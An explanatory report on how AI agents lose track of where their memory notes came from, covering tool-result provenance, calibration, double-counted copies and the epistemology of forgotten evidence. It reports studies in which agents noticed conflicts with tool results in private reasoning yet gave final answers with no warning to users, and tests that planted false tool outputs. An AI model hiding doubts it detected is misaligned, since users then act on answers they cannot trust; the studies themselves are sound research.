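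The models credited 76% of the user's words to the user, but they also credited 62% of their own words to the user, getting 38% right. The difference is only about 15 percentage points, so the 76% doesn't mean that they remembered the user's words well. On the simple two-source model used for people, that difference is equivalent to remembering the source of 15% of the words and guessing the rest, usually guessing the user. With feedback, accuracy was about 57% for both sources, but the same calculation gave a difference of 13 points. On average, then, feedback changed how the models guessed but not how well they could tell the sources apart.

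Without feedback, most models scored close to zero on *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone can distinguish two things, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0 with the shorter lists and 1.6 with the longer ones. When given feedback, Gemma 3 12B got its answers systematically backwards.

A model may fail at this task even with the conversation in its input, partly because its own reply contains both the words it was given and had to copy out and the words it invented. To tell them apart, it has to look back at the previous message. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum input length at their software's default. If some conversations exceeded it, the models would have been guessing about words that were no longer in their input. The task is also very different from normal agent work, where the meaning of a sentence often shows who wrote it.

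If the bias does carry over, it could cause an agent's suggestions to be recorded as the user's preferences. Suppose an agent suggests an aisle seat, the user talks about something else, and the next summary includes "The user prefers an aisle seat". The suggestion now looks like the user's wish, and an agent has good reason to take the user's word about what they want. A rule like the one in *DyadMem*, which bars the agent's output as a source of facts, prevents this only if whatever writes the note can distinguish the agent's words from the user's. This is another reason to have software copy the role label into the note.

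## What becomes of a tool result

A tool result starts out with a better record of its source than anything a user types, because the agent's history shows which tool it called, what it asked for and what came back. In the trip example, the summary reduced two such records to "Visa processing takes ten working days. The invoice is unpaid."

### What a summary can drop

These invented details show what might have stood behind those sentences:

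| Detail | In the agent's history | What the note leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A web search | Whether the figure came from a search, a database or the model's own training |
| Query | "tourist visa processing time" | Whether the figure also applies to a work trip |
| Time | The agent checked the invoice on 3 February | Whether the client has paid since |
| Error message | "Timed out after 100 of 240 invoices" | Whether any other invoices are unpaid |
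| Extent | Two sentences from a longer page | Whether the page goes on to list exceptions |

Error messages are probably the worst thing to lose, because without them a failed search can look like one that found nothing. An agent that reads "No other invoices are unpaid" has no reason to suspect that the query stopped less than halfway through.

Sometimes the agent receives only part of the information behind a result. In experiments reported in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a web search returned up to five results, each with a title, an address, an excerpt and a relevance score. A sub-agent (a second model that takes on part of the job) returned one final report, and the main agent couldn't see how the sub-agent had produced it.

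A summary can also lose a disagreement between results, or the reasons for a conclusion. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse public data, includes a memory design that records the file, field, place, time and step behind each claim. It keeps conflicting claims side by side, where an ordinary summary might keep one figure and drop the other. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes stored verdicts that were accurate when the agent wrote them but later misled it because something they depended on had changed. "There is time to get the visa" could mislead an agent in the same way, since it depends on a processing time that the consulate can change.

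Even a careful source label can be too simple, because a sentence can have more than one source. *LMLineage* (2026) traces sentences from a real agent session with two compactions back to their origins. It attributes one sentence 66% to a tool result and 34% to the model, so the label "source: tool" would be wrong for about a third of it. A summary's description of its own contents is not reliable either. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a summary that included the line "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS" but contained none of those facts.

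### Reports inside reports

A search result is a report of what an author claimed on a page. The visa figure might have started with a consulate. A travel writer put it on a page, a search tool excerpted the page, and a model summarised the excerpt. The consulate may have changed its rules, the writer may have misread them, the excerpt may omit an exception, and the summary may omit the word "usually".

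These four steps can each be fairly reliable and still produce a much less reliable note. If each step gets the claim right 95% of the time (an invented figure), and the errors are independent, the note is right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Errors at different steps also need different remedies. An agent can open the full page if the excerpt is the problem, but it needs a different page if the writer was wrong.

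An agent that records only part of the chain through which a claim reached it can blame the wrong source. When Yang and colleagues planted wrong answers in search results, they had a model rewrite the excerpts but kept each website's domain. An agent that noted "According to the embassy's website" would have blamed the embassy for an error introduced by the search tool. The clumsier note "A web search returned an excerpt from the embassy's website" would have been true.

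### Semantic laundering

Some tools return only another model's opinion. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that agent software confuses how information arrived with why anyone should believe it. Their argument is philosophical, with no experiments.

They define a claim's warrant as the chain that links it to observations through acceptable rules of inference. In symbols, warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩, where *O* is the set of observations behind claim *P*, and *I* is the set of rules that lead from those observations to *P*. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, externally validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation, so a more fluent or confident explanation adds none.

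Semantic laundering happens when a weakly justified claim crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as well justified even though nothing has added to its justification. Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to the Gettier problem in philosophy, in which a person has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck.

They divide tools into three classes:

- **Observers** read the state of the world, as a sensor or a database query does.
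- **Computation tools** transform existing observations by fixed rules, for example by sorting or filtering them.
- **Generators** produce new claims, as a language model does.

They argue that software may file results from observers and computation tools as observations, but must never file results from generators that way. Common agent software, they say, ignores the difference. In their sample program, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert", which passes the question to a second language model. The software files the reply under the role "tool", as it would a database record.

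Suppose the agent in the trip example has a "travel expert" tool built this way:

1. The agent asks whether applying for the visa on 20 February leaves enough time before the 12 March deadline.
2. The second model replies, "Probably, if processing takes ten working days."
3. The software files the reply as a tool result.
4. At the next compaction, the summary reads, "Travel check confirmed that 20 February is early enough."

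Nobody has contacted the consulate or the conference organisers. The claim still rests on Dana's half-remembered date and an unidentified web page, as it did before the agent asked. But "travel check confirmed" sounds as if someone checked independently, and a later agent might book a non-refundable flight because of it.

### Do the three classes hold up?

The distinction between observing and generating is useful, but tools that observe vary widely in quality. A database query observes a record, which may not match the world. If the client paid this morning and the bookkeeper enters payments on Fridays, the query accurately returns an outdated record. Web search is harder to classify because it observes what a page contains, which may be a guess, an advertisement or text generated by a language model.

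Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code allows for some of this by giving an observer's result strong warrant only if its status is "confirmed". But it doesn't specify who confirms the result or how, which is the difficult part.

Computation tools have a similar problem. A code executor runs a program exactly as written, but in an agent, a model usually wrote the program. The executor can also count the days to 12 March correctly without making Dana's date any more reliable.

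Trained predictors don't fit neatly into any class because they apply a fixed calculation to real data but return a guess. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave an agent a classifier that assigned research papers to 40 subject areas using citation links. The classifier was right 30% to 71% of the time, depending on how often a paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its subject. The agent's answers matched the classifier's at least 97.6% of the time. The classifier could also return a score that flagged likely errors, but in 83% of cases the agent asked for the label and made no further calls. The models were small and old (Qwen2.5, with up to 7 billion parameters), and the prompt encouraged them to use the tool.

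Excluding every generator also seems too strict. A sub-agent that reads a contract the main agent hasn't opened brings back new information, even though a language model writes the report. This information should count under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of warrant, but their rule about tool classes excludes it. If a model has been right in 95 of 100 similar cases, that record is also a set of observations that gives some reason to believe its next answer, although Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a generator's quality adds nothing to warrant.

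Their main theorem is that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions:

- The software treats statements from the agent and from tools as interchangeable.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool.
- Statements written by models may influence which claims the system lets the agent assert.

The conclusion follows mostly from these assumptions. If software files a model's output as an observation, and observations support the agent's claims, then one model's output can support another's. Under the third assumption, such statements only *may* have an influence, so nothing prevents circular justification, but it need not happen every time. An agent whose tools are all sensors would avoid the problem.

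Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to software that labels generators and keeps their output out of the observations. They say its assumptions describe the dominant kind of agent software, but they don't measure how common that kind is. The theorem concerns how software files a result, and it takes experiments to find out whether a model gives more weight to text with a "tool" label.

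### How often agents accept wrong results

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models by altering what three tools returned: a web search, a sub-agent and a code executor. For web search, they asked 418 factual questions and edited the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as that Olaf Scholz is the current German chancellor. For the sub-agent, they took summaries of 45 papers and novels and replaced one main claim in each. One altered summary said that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. For the code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems, multiplied or divided the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

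The adoption rate is how often an agent put the wrong content in its final answer after receiving it from a tool. The override rate is the adoption rate for items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
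| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents sometimes accepted absurd results too. When the search results answered an unrelated question, such as giving "11" for the German chancellor, agents repeated the answer 12.6% of the time. They accepted 24.5% of arithmetic results that were off by a factor of about 2 to 101.

Caution with one tool didn't carry over to others. Muse Glimmer 30B accepted only 4.9% of the wrong arithmetic but 67.7% of the wrong search answers. In a smaller test with 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which might do better.

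Accepting a wrong result is sometimes reasonable. A model's information about who holds an office may be out of date, so it should often prefer a search. The editing also made the relevant results agree with each other. But outdated information can't explain every override, because the override rate was still 54% for questions whose answers never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

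Trusting a code executor is even more reasonable, since real ones seldom get arithmetic wrong. The study measures what happens when tools fail, not how often they fail. Agents were more careful when an error was obvious, accepting 15% of wrong results that reversed the sign and 56% of those that kept it.

When tools fail, an agent can do worse than it would with no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The model scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when the researchers shuffled the results.

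### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

Many agents accepted wrong results they had already questioned. Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where they adopted wrong arithmetic. The reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases and the correct value in 73% and 64%, but the final answers included a warning to the user in only 0% and 7%.

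Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted wrong search or code results included a warning. More than half of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and the figure was 1.5% without that model. It is harder to tell what the GPT and Gemini models detected, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. The conflict label also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, so some of the labeled conflicts may have been minor.

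Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between detecting an error and acting on it. In logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the puzzle.

A memory write may receive only the agent's answer. If the agent expresses doubt about a tool result only in its private reasoning, the doubt is lost before the answer is summarised, and even a perfectly faithful summariser would store a wrong result as fact.

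### Does a tool result carry extra authority?

To see whether the format matters, Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same kinds of wrong content in three ways: as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a "Context" heading. These are the adoption rates:

| Content | Tool result | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's report | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
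| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The label may not have caused the large drop for code output. In the tool version, the prompt had told the agent to use the executor, and the agent had written a program and received its output. In the other versions, it read a number that someone else had supplied. An agent has more reason to believe the output of a program it has just run, and is more likely to do the calculation itself when it is only given a number. The search comparison is also imperfect, because agents with the tool chose their own queries while the others all read a fixed set of results. Search results and sub-agent reports had about as much influence when presented as text from the user as they did as tool results, so these figures aren't evidence that models trust tools more in general.

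Kawada and Kellis ran a cleaner test. They gave nine models the same wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, either in a user's sentence or as a tool result, and all nine adopted it more often as a tool result. The tool's name made little difference, but the user's wording mattered a lot. Every model adopted the answer more often after "My calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points.

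The models can't tell from these words whether the user really had a calculator. Kawada and Kellis distinguish between the origin a text claims, the role of the message it appears in, and an origin that something outside the text has authenticated. A note can easily claim a false origin. For example, a summariser that turns a model's estimate into "Calculations show" may add authority that the estimate never had.

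*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) found that the extra authority of a tool result can disappear when other text is equally prominent. Claude Opus 5 had to give an item's assigned colour code or abstain. It adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 four days later. It never adopted one from an earlier assistant message. But when the instructions announced both a tool result and a plain-text record, it adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials if the code was in the tool result and in all 60 if it was in the plain text. The task was artificial, and the model had no evidence that the codes were false, so following the record was a reasonable reading of the instructions.

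### Labels and instructions

Agents seem to adjust their trust very little to the source of a result, even when the source is labelled. Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told six models to consider the source. Average adoption fell from 75.4% without labels to between 71.1% and 72.4% with them, and it hardly mattered whether the label named a news agency or a social network.

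Reliability labels had a slightly clearer effect. Adoption was 70.3% for results labeled "Low" and 74.9% for those labeled "High". Without an instruction to consider the labels, none made a statistically reliable difference on average.

Source labels had more influence in Schuster and colleagues' tests, where two claims conflicted. Here the altered results all supported the same wrong answer, so distrusting the source didn't give the agent another answer to choose. The labels may also have looked odd, because the results kept their original domains and a page labeled "Reddit" could show another site's address. Larger models might respond more to the labels, since *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that preferences between sources are stronger in larger models and vary with context.

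Explicit warnings also have limits. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) added a one-sentence warning that a retrieved excerpt was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on its suggested answer. The warning reduced the excerpt's influence on both models tested but didn't remove it, whether the advice came from "a professor" or "my dog".

In another of Bronder's tests, the tool result had ten added fields, including one that marked it "unchecked". Claude adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as without the added fields. It used a correct record in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the fields. The fields may have made Claude less likely to use correct records without making it better at rejecting false ones, although the samples are too small to be sure.

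Instructions about what to do with a suspicious result worked somewhat better. Yang and colleagues tried three, again with six models:

- **Compare the result with what the model already knows.** Adoption of wrong results fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, depending on the tool. But with correct search results, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and one model dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%.
- **Check a conflicting result in a different way.** Adoption fell by 5 points for search, 4 for the sub-agent and 10 for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.
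- **Tell the user about conflicts.** Adoption fell by only 1 to 3 points.

Further training helped little. The largest reduction was 4.7 points, in one model that also became 1.7 points less accurate when the tool results were correct.

### From fresh results to stored notes

Yang and colleagues tested agents on fresh tool results, not saved notes, so their percentages don't show how often an agent would act on a wrong memory. An agent with a fresh result can see its own query and the pages the result came from. In the study, agents often made extra tool calls when results were wrong, especially with the code executor. An agent that reads only the note "Visa processing takes ten working days" has fewer clues that anything needs checking. Agents therefore seem unlikely to question a note more than a fresh result, but none of these studies tested this directly.

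Arithmetic might be an exception. If a wrong total loses influence when it appears as ordinary text, an agent might redo a calculation that it finds in a note. But this doesn't help with claims that the agent can't work out for itself, such as whether a client has paid an invoice.

The experiments with labels suggest that adding "source: web search" to the visa note would do little unless the agent later found a different processing time. But the agent could more easily follow an instruction to check doubtful claims if the note included the original query and page address.

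How the agent reads its notes could matter too. Bronder describes an agent that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves this without checking. Four days later, the agent looks up the customer in a new session, and the note comes back as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like an entry from a customer database.

In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the memory tool is an observer, because it accurately returns what is in the store. Their rule about tool classes therefore can't distinguish the invoice record from the travel expert's opinion when the memory tool returns them, unless the software recorded which tool each one came from when it made the notes.

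## What the loss does to calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence in claims matches the share of them that are true. Of the notes it reads with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibration isn't hard to achieve if forecasts don't have to be informative. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

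The Brier score penalises both faults. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a single claim, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22. (Brier added the scores for "rain" and "no rain", so his original figures are twice as large.) An agent's notes can degrade in the same order, from showing which claims are doubtful, to showing only how many are, to giving the wrong number.

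### Three ways to read the same notes

Suppose a note has probability *r* of being true and the agent reads it with confidence *c*. The score is (1 − *c*)² if the note is true and *c*² if it is false, so the expected score is:

*r*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *r*)*c*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*c* − *r*)²

The first term on the right remains even if the agent knows *r* exactly, because a source that is right 80% of the time is still sometimes wrong. The second term is the penalty for misplaced confidence.

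Now let each source *s* supply a share *w*ₛ of the notes, with reliability *r*ₛ. The average reliability is *R* = Σ *w*ₛ*r*ₛ. There are three cases:

- **The agent knows the sources.** It sets *c* = *r*ₛ for each note, the penalty disappears, and the expected score is Σ *w*ₛ*r*ₛ(1 − *r*ₛ).
- **The agent has lost the sources but knows the average.** It sets *c* = *R* for every note. This adds a penalty of Σ *w*ₛ(*r*ₛ − *R*)², which is the variance of reliability across the notes. The total simplifies to *R*(1 − *R*).
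- **The agent reads every note with the same confidence *c*, whatever the average.** The expected score is *R*(1 − *R*) + (*c* − *R*)².

In the trip example, suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of the notes come from the database, 30% from the user and 20% from web searches, with reliabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.60. The average reliability is 0.855, but an agent that takes flat statements as fact might assign them all a confidence of 0.97.

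| Notes from | Reliability | Score if the agent knows the sources | Score at 0.855 | Score at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| User | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.189 |
| Web search | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.305 | 0.377 |
| All notes | 0.855 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

Losing the sources worsens the score by 0.023, and overconfidence worsens it by another 0.013. The overconfident agent does well on database notes, so a developer who tested it mainly on those would miss the problem. The agent that uses only the average is perfectly calibrated over all its notes, but it assigns too little confidence to database notes and too much to web notes.

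### Why recalibration is not enough

A developer could check a sample of notes, find that 85.5% are true, and lower the agent's confidence to match. This would remove the 0.013 but leave the 0.023. Zhu and Ebert describe the same limit in a guide to checking weather forecasts. Statistical correction can fix a forecast's calibration, but it can't improve how well the forecast separates one kind of case from another.

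Statisticians call the remaining loss "grouping loss". *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes it as the variation in true probabilities among items that received the same score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives an extreme example: half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the forecast is always 0.5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.09.

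A bare note causes grouping loss because it puts the invoice record and the travel page in one group. If the notes recorded only whether a claim came from the database, the other half of the notes would have an average reliability of 0.72, and the overall score would be 0.106. That yes-or-no label would recover nearly four-fifths of what the agent lost by not keeping its sources. Distinguishing claims made by users from those found on web pages would recover the rest.

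### What the agent does with its confidence

A difference between 0.101 and 0.137 looks small, but it can completely change what an agent does. Suppose the agent acts on a note only if its confidence is above 0.9. This rule makes sense if a wrong action costs nine times as much as a right one gains, because the expected gain and loss are then equal at 0.9. With 1,000 notes, and counting each right action as a gain of 1:

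| Agent | Notes it acts on | Wrong actions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the sources | 500 | 5 | 450 |
| Knows only the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads notes as fact | 1,000 | 145 | −450 |

The agent that knows its sources acts only on notes from the database. When an agent reads every note as fact, it acts on all of them and is wrong 14.5% of the time. Of its 145 errors, 140 come from the user's claims and web pages.

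The agent that knows only the average would check or ask about every note instead of acting on it, including the 500 from the database. Brier pointed out in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show that the forecasts are useful, and that the most useful forecasts tend to be near 0 or 1. An agent that doesn't know where its notes came from has no good reason to give any of them a probability near 1.

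The damage depends on how confident an agent must be before it acts. For a low-stakes, reversible action, such as adding a date to a draft itinerary, a confidence of 0.5 might be enough, and then all three agents would act on every note. Losing the sources affects a decision only when some sources warrant confidence above the threshold and others below it.

Errors also build up when a plan depends on several notes. "There is time to get the visa before the deadline" relies on a claim from the user and a claim from a web page. If errors in the two are independent, both claims are right with probability 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. An agent that assigns each claim a probability of 0.97 books the flight because it calculates a 0.94 probability that both are right.

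### One report counted as three

If the same claim appears in memory several times, an agent that hasn't recorded the sources may treat the copies as independent evidence.

Suppose the claim about the deadline starts at even odds, and the user's report raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Three independent reports, each this reliable, would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 0.985. If the agent has one report stored in three notes, the probability is still 0.80. Counting just two of those notes as independent would raise the agent's estimate to 0.94, above the threshold for acting.

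Agents can create such copies by saving their own replies. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, an answer that was wrong for the question at hand, and later added a verified correction. When the systems stored the wrong answer once, or searched for it six times without saving anything, the model never repeated it after the correction and was right about 98% of the time. When each of the six searches also saved a derived note to memory, the model repeated the wrong answer 20% to 23% of the time and its accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%.

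The benchmark forced these write-backs, so its figures don't show how often agents make them on their own. The copies gave a claim more influence without adding evidence. The model may have counted them as separate evidence, or it may have lacked evidence because they took up places in the search results that the correction needed.

When several agents share a memory, the problem can reinforce itself. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan et al., 2026) describes how notes with a common origin can form a false majority, whose conclusion then goes back into memory as new evidence.

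### Data incest

Engineers encountered this problem in sensor networks and named it "data incest". One sensor sends an estimate to a second, which combines it with its own reading and sends the result back. If the first sensor treats the reply as new information, it counts its own reading twice. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) describes the problem as information reaching the same point by two different paths.

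People also mistake echoes of their own opinions for independent confirmation. In an example from *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), a diner rates a restaurant poorly, later sees another poor rating, and takes it as confirmation, even though the second reviewer may have been influenced by the diner's own rating. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) reports an experiment with pairs of people in which exchanges that could produce data incest occurred 79% of the time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this had changed anyone's decision.

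An agent and its user can form the same loop. The agent reads "The deadline is 12 March" in its notes and mentions the date in a reply. The user, who was unsure of the date in February, then writes "since the deadline is 12 March, book the 9th". The agent could store this in memory as a second, more confident statement from the user. Even a correct label ("source: user") wouldn't show that the user got the date back from the agent.

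### Why the wording can't settle it

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that an agent can't, in general, spot copies by comparing notes. Suppose two notes make the same claim, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that the claim is true is 0.80. If they are independent, it is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. The notes read the same in both cases, so any probability the agent chooses will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

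Bara then had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate revenue. A program combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, it did so 93% of the time, so the drop came from sharing a memo and not from the number of estimates.

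Bara also tried grouping reports by how similar their wording was. The estimated number of sources changed by 1.4 when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the true number rose from one to four. The test was deliberately hard and used artificial wording, but agents do reword claims when they write them to memory, and two organisations can publish the same date in nearly the same words.

### Combining notes that may be copies

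Engineers have a cautious method for combining estimates when they don't know how far the errors overlap. It is called covariance intersection. For two measurements of one quantity with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the combined variance *v* is given by:

1/*v* = *ω*/*v*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*v*₂

Here *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would halve the variance. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because the weights add up to 1, so agreement alone can't make the result more precise.

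The counterpart for notes is to average the logarithms of the odds instead of adding them. Three notes at 4 to 1 then give combined odds of 4 to 1, which is correct if they are copies. If they are independent, the agent ends up with a probability of 0.80 when it should have 0.985. *State Estimation* (2026) likewise criticizes the original method as pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated.

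Most real cases lie between fully independent reports and exact repeats. Two readings of the same long page aren't independent, but the second may catch something the first missed. For measurements with equal variances and equally correlated errors, Bara shows that *m* reports are worth *m* ÷ [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)] independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation. Three reports are worth three independent ones when *ρ* is 0, one when it is 1, and 1.5 when it is 0.5. An agent has to know something about where its notes came from to choose a sensible *ρ*.

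### How well models count

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether language models correctly discount reports that depend on each other. Each puzzle had two sources with three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so each puzzle had an exact answer. When a source's three reports were certain to agree, together they were worth only one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth 2.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at every level of dependence.

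The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic. But when the prompt in a follow-up test described the dependence in words and withheld some of the figures, the two models matched the exact answer in only 32% and 44% of cases. Some loss was unavoidable because they had less information, and a bare note provides even less.

Telling a model to count each source once is a risky fix. The instruction improved Haiku's Brier score by 0.030 when reports from the same source were copies, but worsened it by 0.030 when they were independent. It also worsened the scores of Opus and Sol by 0.044 when the reports were independent, because both models followed the instruction and threw away good evidence.

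Agents also receive copies from outside. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The study then tested models on false claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reprints from different outlets instead of one report, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, another small model. A note that all the reprints came from one wire story made little difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it.

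These are older models, and acceptance by the two small ones fell again with five or ten copies, so they weren't simply counting them. But the experiment shows that one sentence about a shared origin can remove the effect of repetition in a model that uses that information, though not every model does. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that can recognise that several medical papers report the same trial but still give the papers too much weight when they judge a claim.

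### How much a source label can recover

The 0.101 in the worked example is a best case because it assumes that the agent knows each source's reliability and uses it. An agent that reads "source: web search" and still gives the claim a confidence of 0.97 gains nothing from the label. Kwon's agents mostly ignored attributions when the wording was confident, and reliability labels on search results had only a slight effect in Yang and colleagues' tests. *MemCalib* (2026) also found that leading models often give stored claims too much or too little influence. Software could instead convert the source into a probability and apply the threshold, which would avoid relying on the model.

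A source's reliability also varies by topic. The user's 0.80 could be the average of 0.98 for claims about their own wishes and 0.62 for claims about other people's decisions, in equal numbers. Separating the two would lower the overall score from 0.101 to 0.091, and the agent could then act on claims about the user's wishes as well as on the database. A single figure for "web search" likewise doesn't distinguish a consulate's page from a travel blog.

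Finally, the agent or its developer has to learn these reliabilities by checking notes. If someone checks *n* notes from each source and uses the share that were right, the error in the estimates adds an average of 0.101 ÷ *n* to the score. With five checks per source this is 0.020, which nearly cancels the 0.023 improvement from the labels. With 50 it is 0.002. High thresholds need more evidence, since a source that is right only 90% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 29 checks in a row. Splitting sources by topic leaves fewer checked notes in each group, so very fine distinctions may not be worth making. Checking notes that don't identify their source reveals only the average reliability, not the reliability of any one source.

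## What one may believe when the source is forgotten

An agent that reads "The deadline is 12 March" in its notes has to decide whether to rely on it, even if nobody knows where the date came from. People are often in the same position, since few remember who first told them about Columbus. Someone who gave up every belief whose source they had forgotten would have very few left, so most philosophers think people may keep many such beliefs. They disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different advice for an agent.

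### The problem of forgotten evidence

The best-known example comes from *Internalism Exposed* (Goldman, 1999). Sally reads in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people, and reasonably believes it. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and she has come across no other evidence for or against it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified.

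Goldman was arguing against internalism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is in the believer's own mind. Sally no longer remembers the newspaper, so an internalist has to find something else in her mind to support the belief, such as her knowledge that her memory is usually accurate. Goldman replied with a second version of the story, in which Sally read about broccoli in a disreputable tabloid and has forgotten that source too. Her mind now contains the same support in both versions, so if trust in her memory justifies the belief in one, it also does in the other. Goldman thinks the belief is unjustified in the tabloid version because Sally was careless when she formed it.

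Goldman concluded that a belief's history matters even after the believer has forgotten it. Some internalists could agree, because the "diachronic" internalism that Barnett describes in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* also counts past states of mind, and Sally's differ between the two stories.

An agent's notes create the same problem, because a bare note reads the same whether its source was good or bad.

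### Memory as preservation

Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, begins with Descartes's observation that nobody can hold every step of a long deduction in mind at once. A mathematician who reaches the last line has to rely on memory for the earlier ones. Burge argued, there and in a 1997 paper, that memory preserves a belief together with its warrant, which is whatever made it reasonable. On this view, the mathematician doesn't need an extra premise such as "my memory is reliable". Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory, and the Limits of the A Priori*, explain that only observation can settle how reliable memory is, so needing that premise would make a long proof an argument from observation, which it doesn't seem to be.

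Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, states preservationism precisely and then argues against it. On this view, if someone forms a justified belief and retains it in memory, the belief remains justified unless something counts against it. Many preservationists also hold that memory can't improve a belief's justification, so a belief that was unjustified at the start stays unjustified.

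On this view, a flat note has no more warrant than the remark it came from, however confidently it is worded. The note about the deadline still rests on the user's vague memory of what Dana said. The note "The invoice is unpaid" has the warrant the database gave it when the agent ran the query.

The deadline note may not count as a preserved belief, because Frise's definition requires the same belief at the earlier and later times. Before compaction, the agent had good reason to believe only that the user thought the deadline was 12 March. The note that the deadline is 12 March is a different claim and needs its own support.

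*Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation* (Lawlor, 2002) describes Christensen and Kornblith's objection to Burge that human memory is reconstructive. People rebuild what they remember, so relying on memory requires new assumptions about how well they rebuild it. This objection is even stronger for agents, because a model composes each summary as new text. A store that keeps every message word for word is much closer to the kind of memory Burge had in mind.

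### Can memory create justification?

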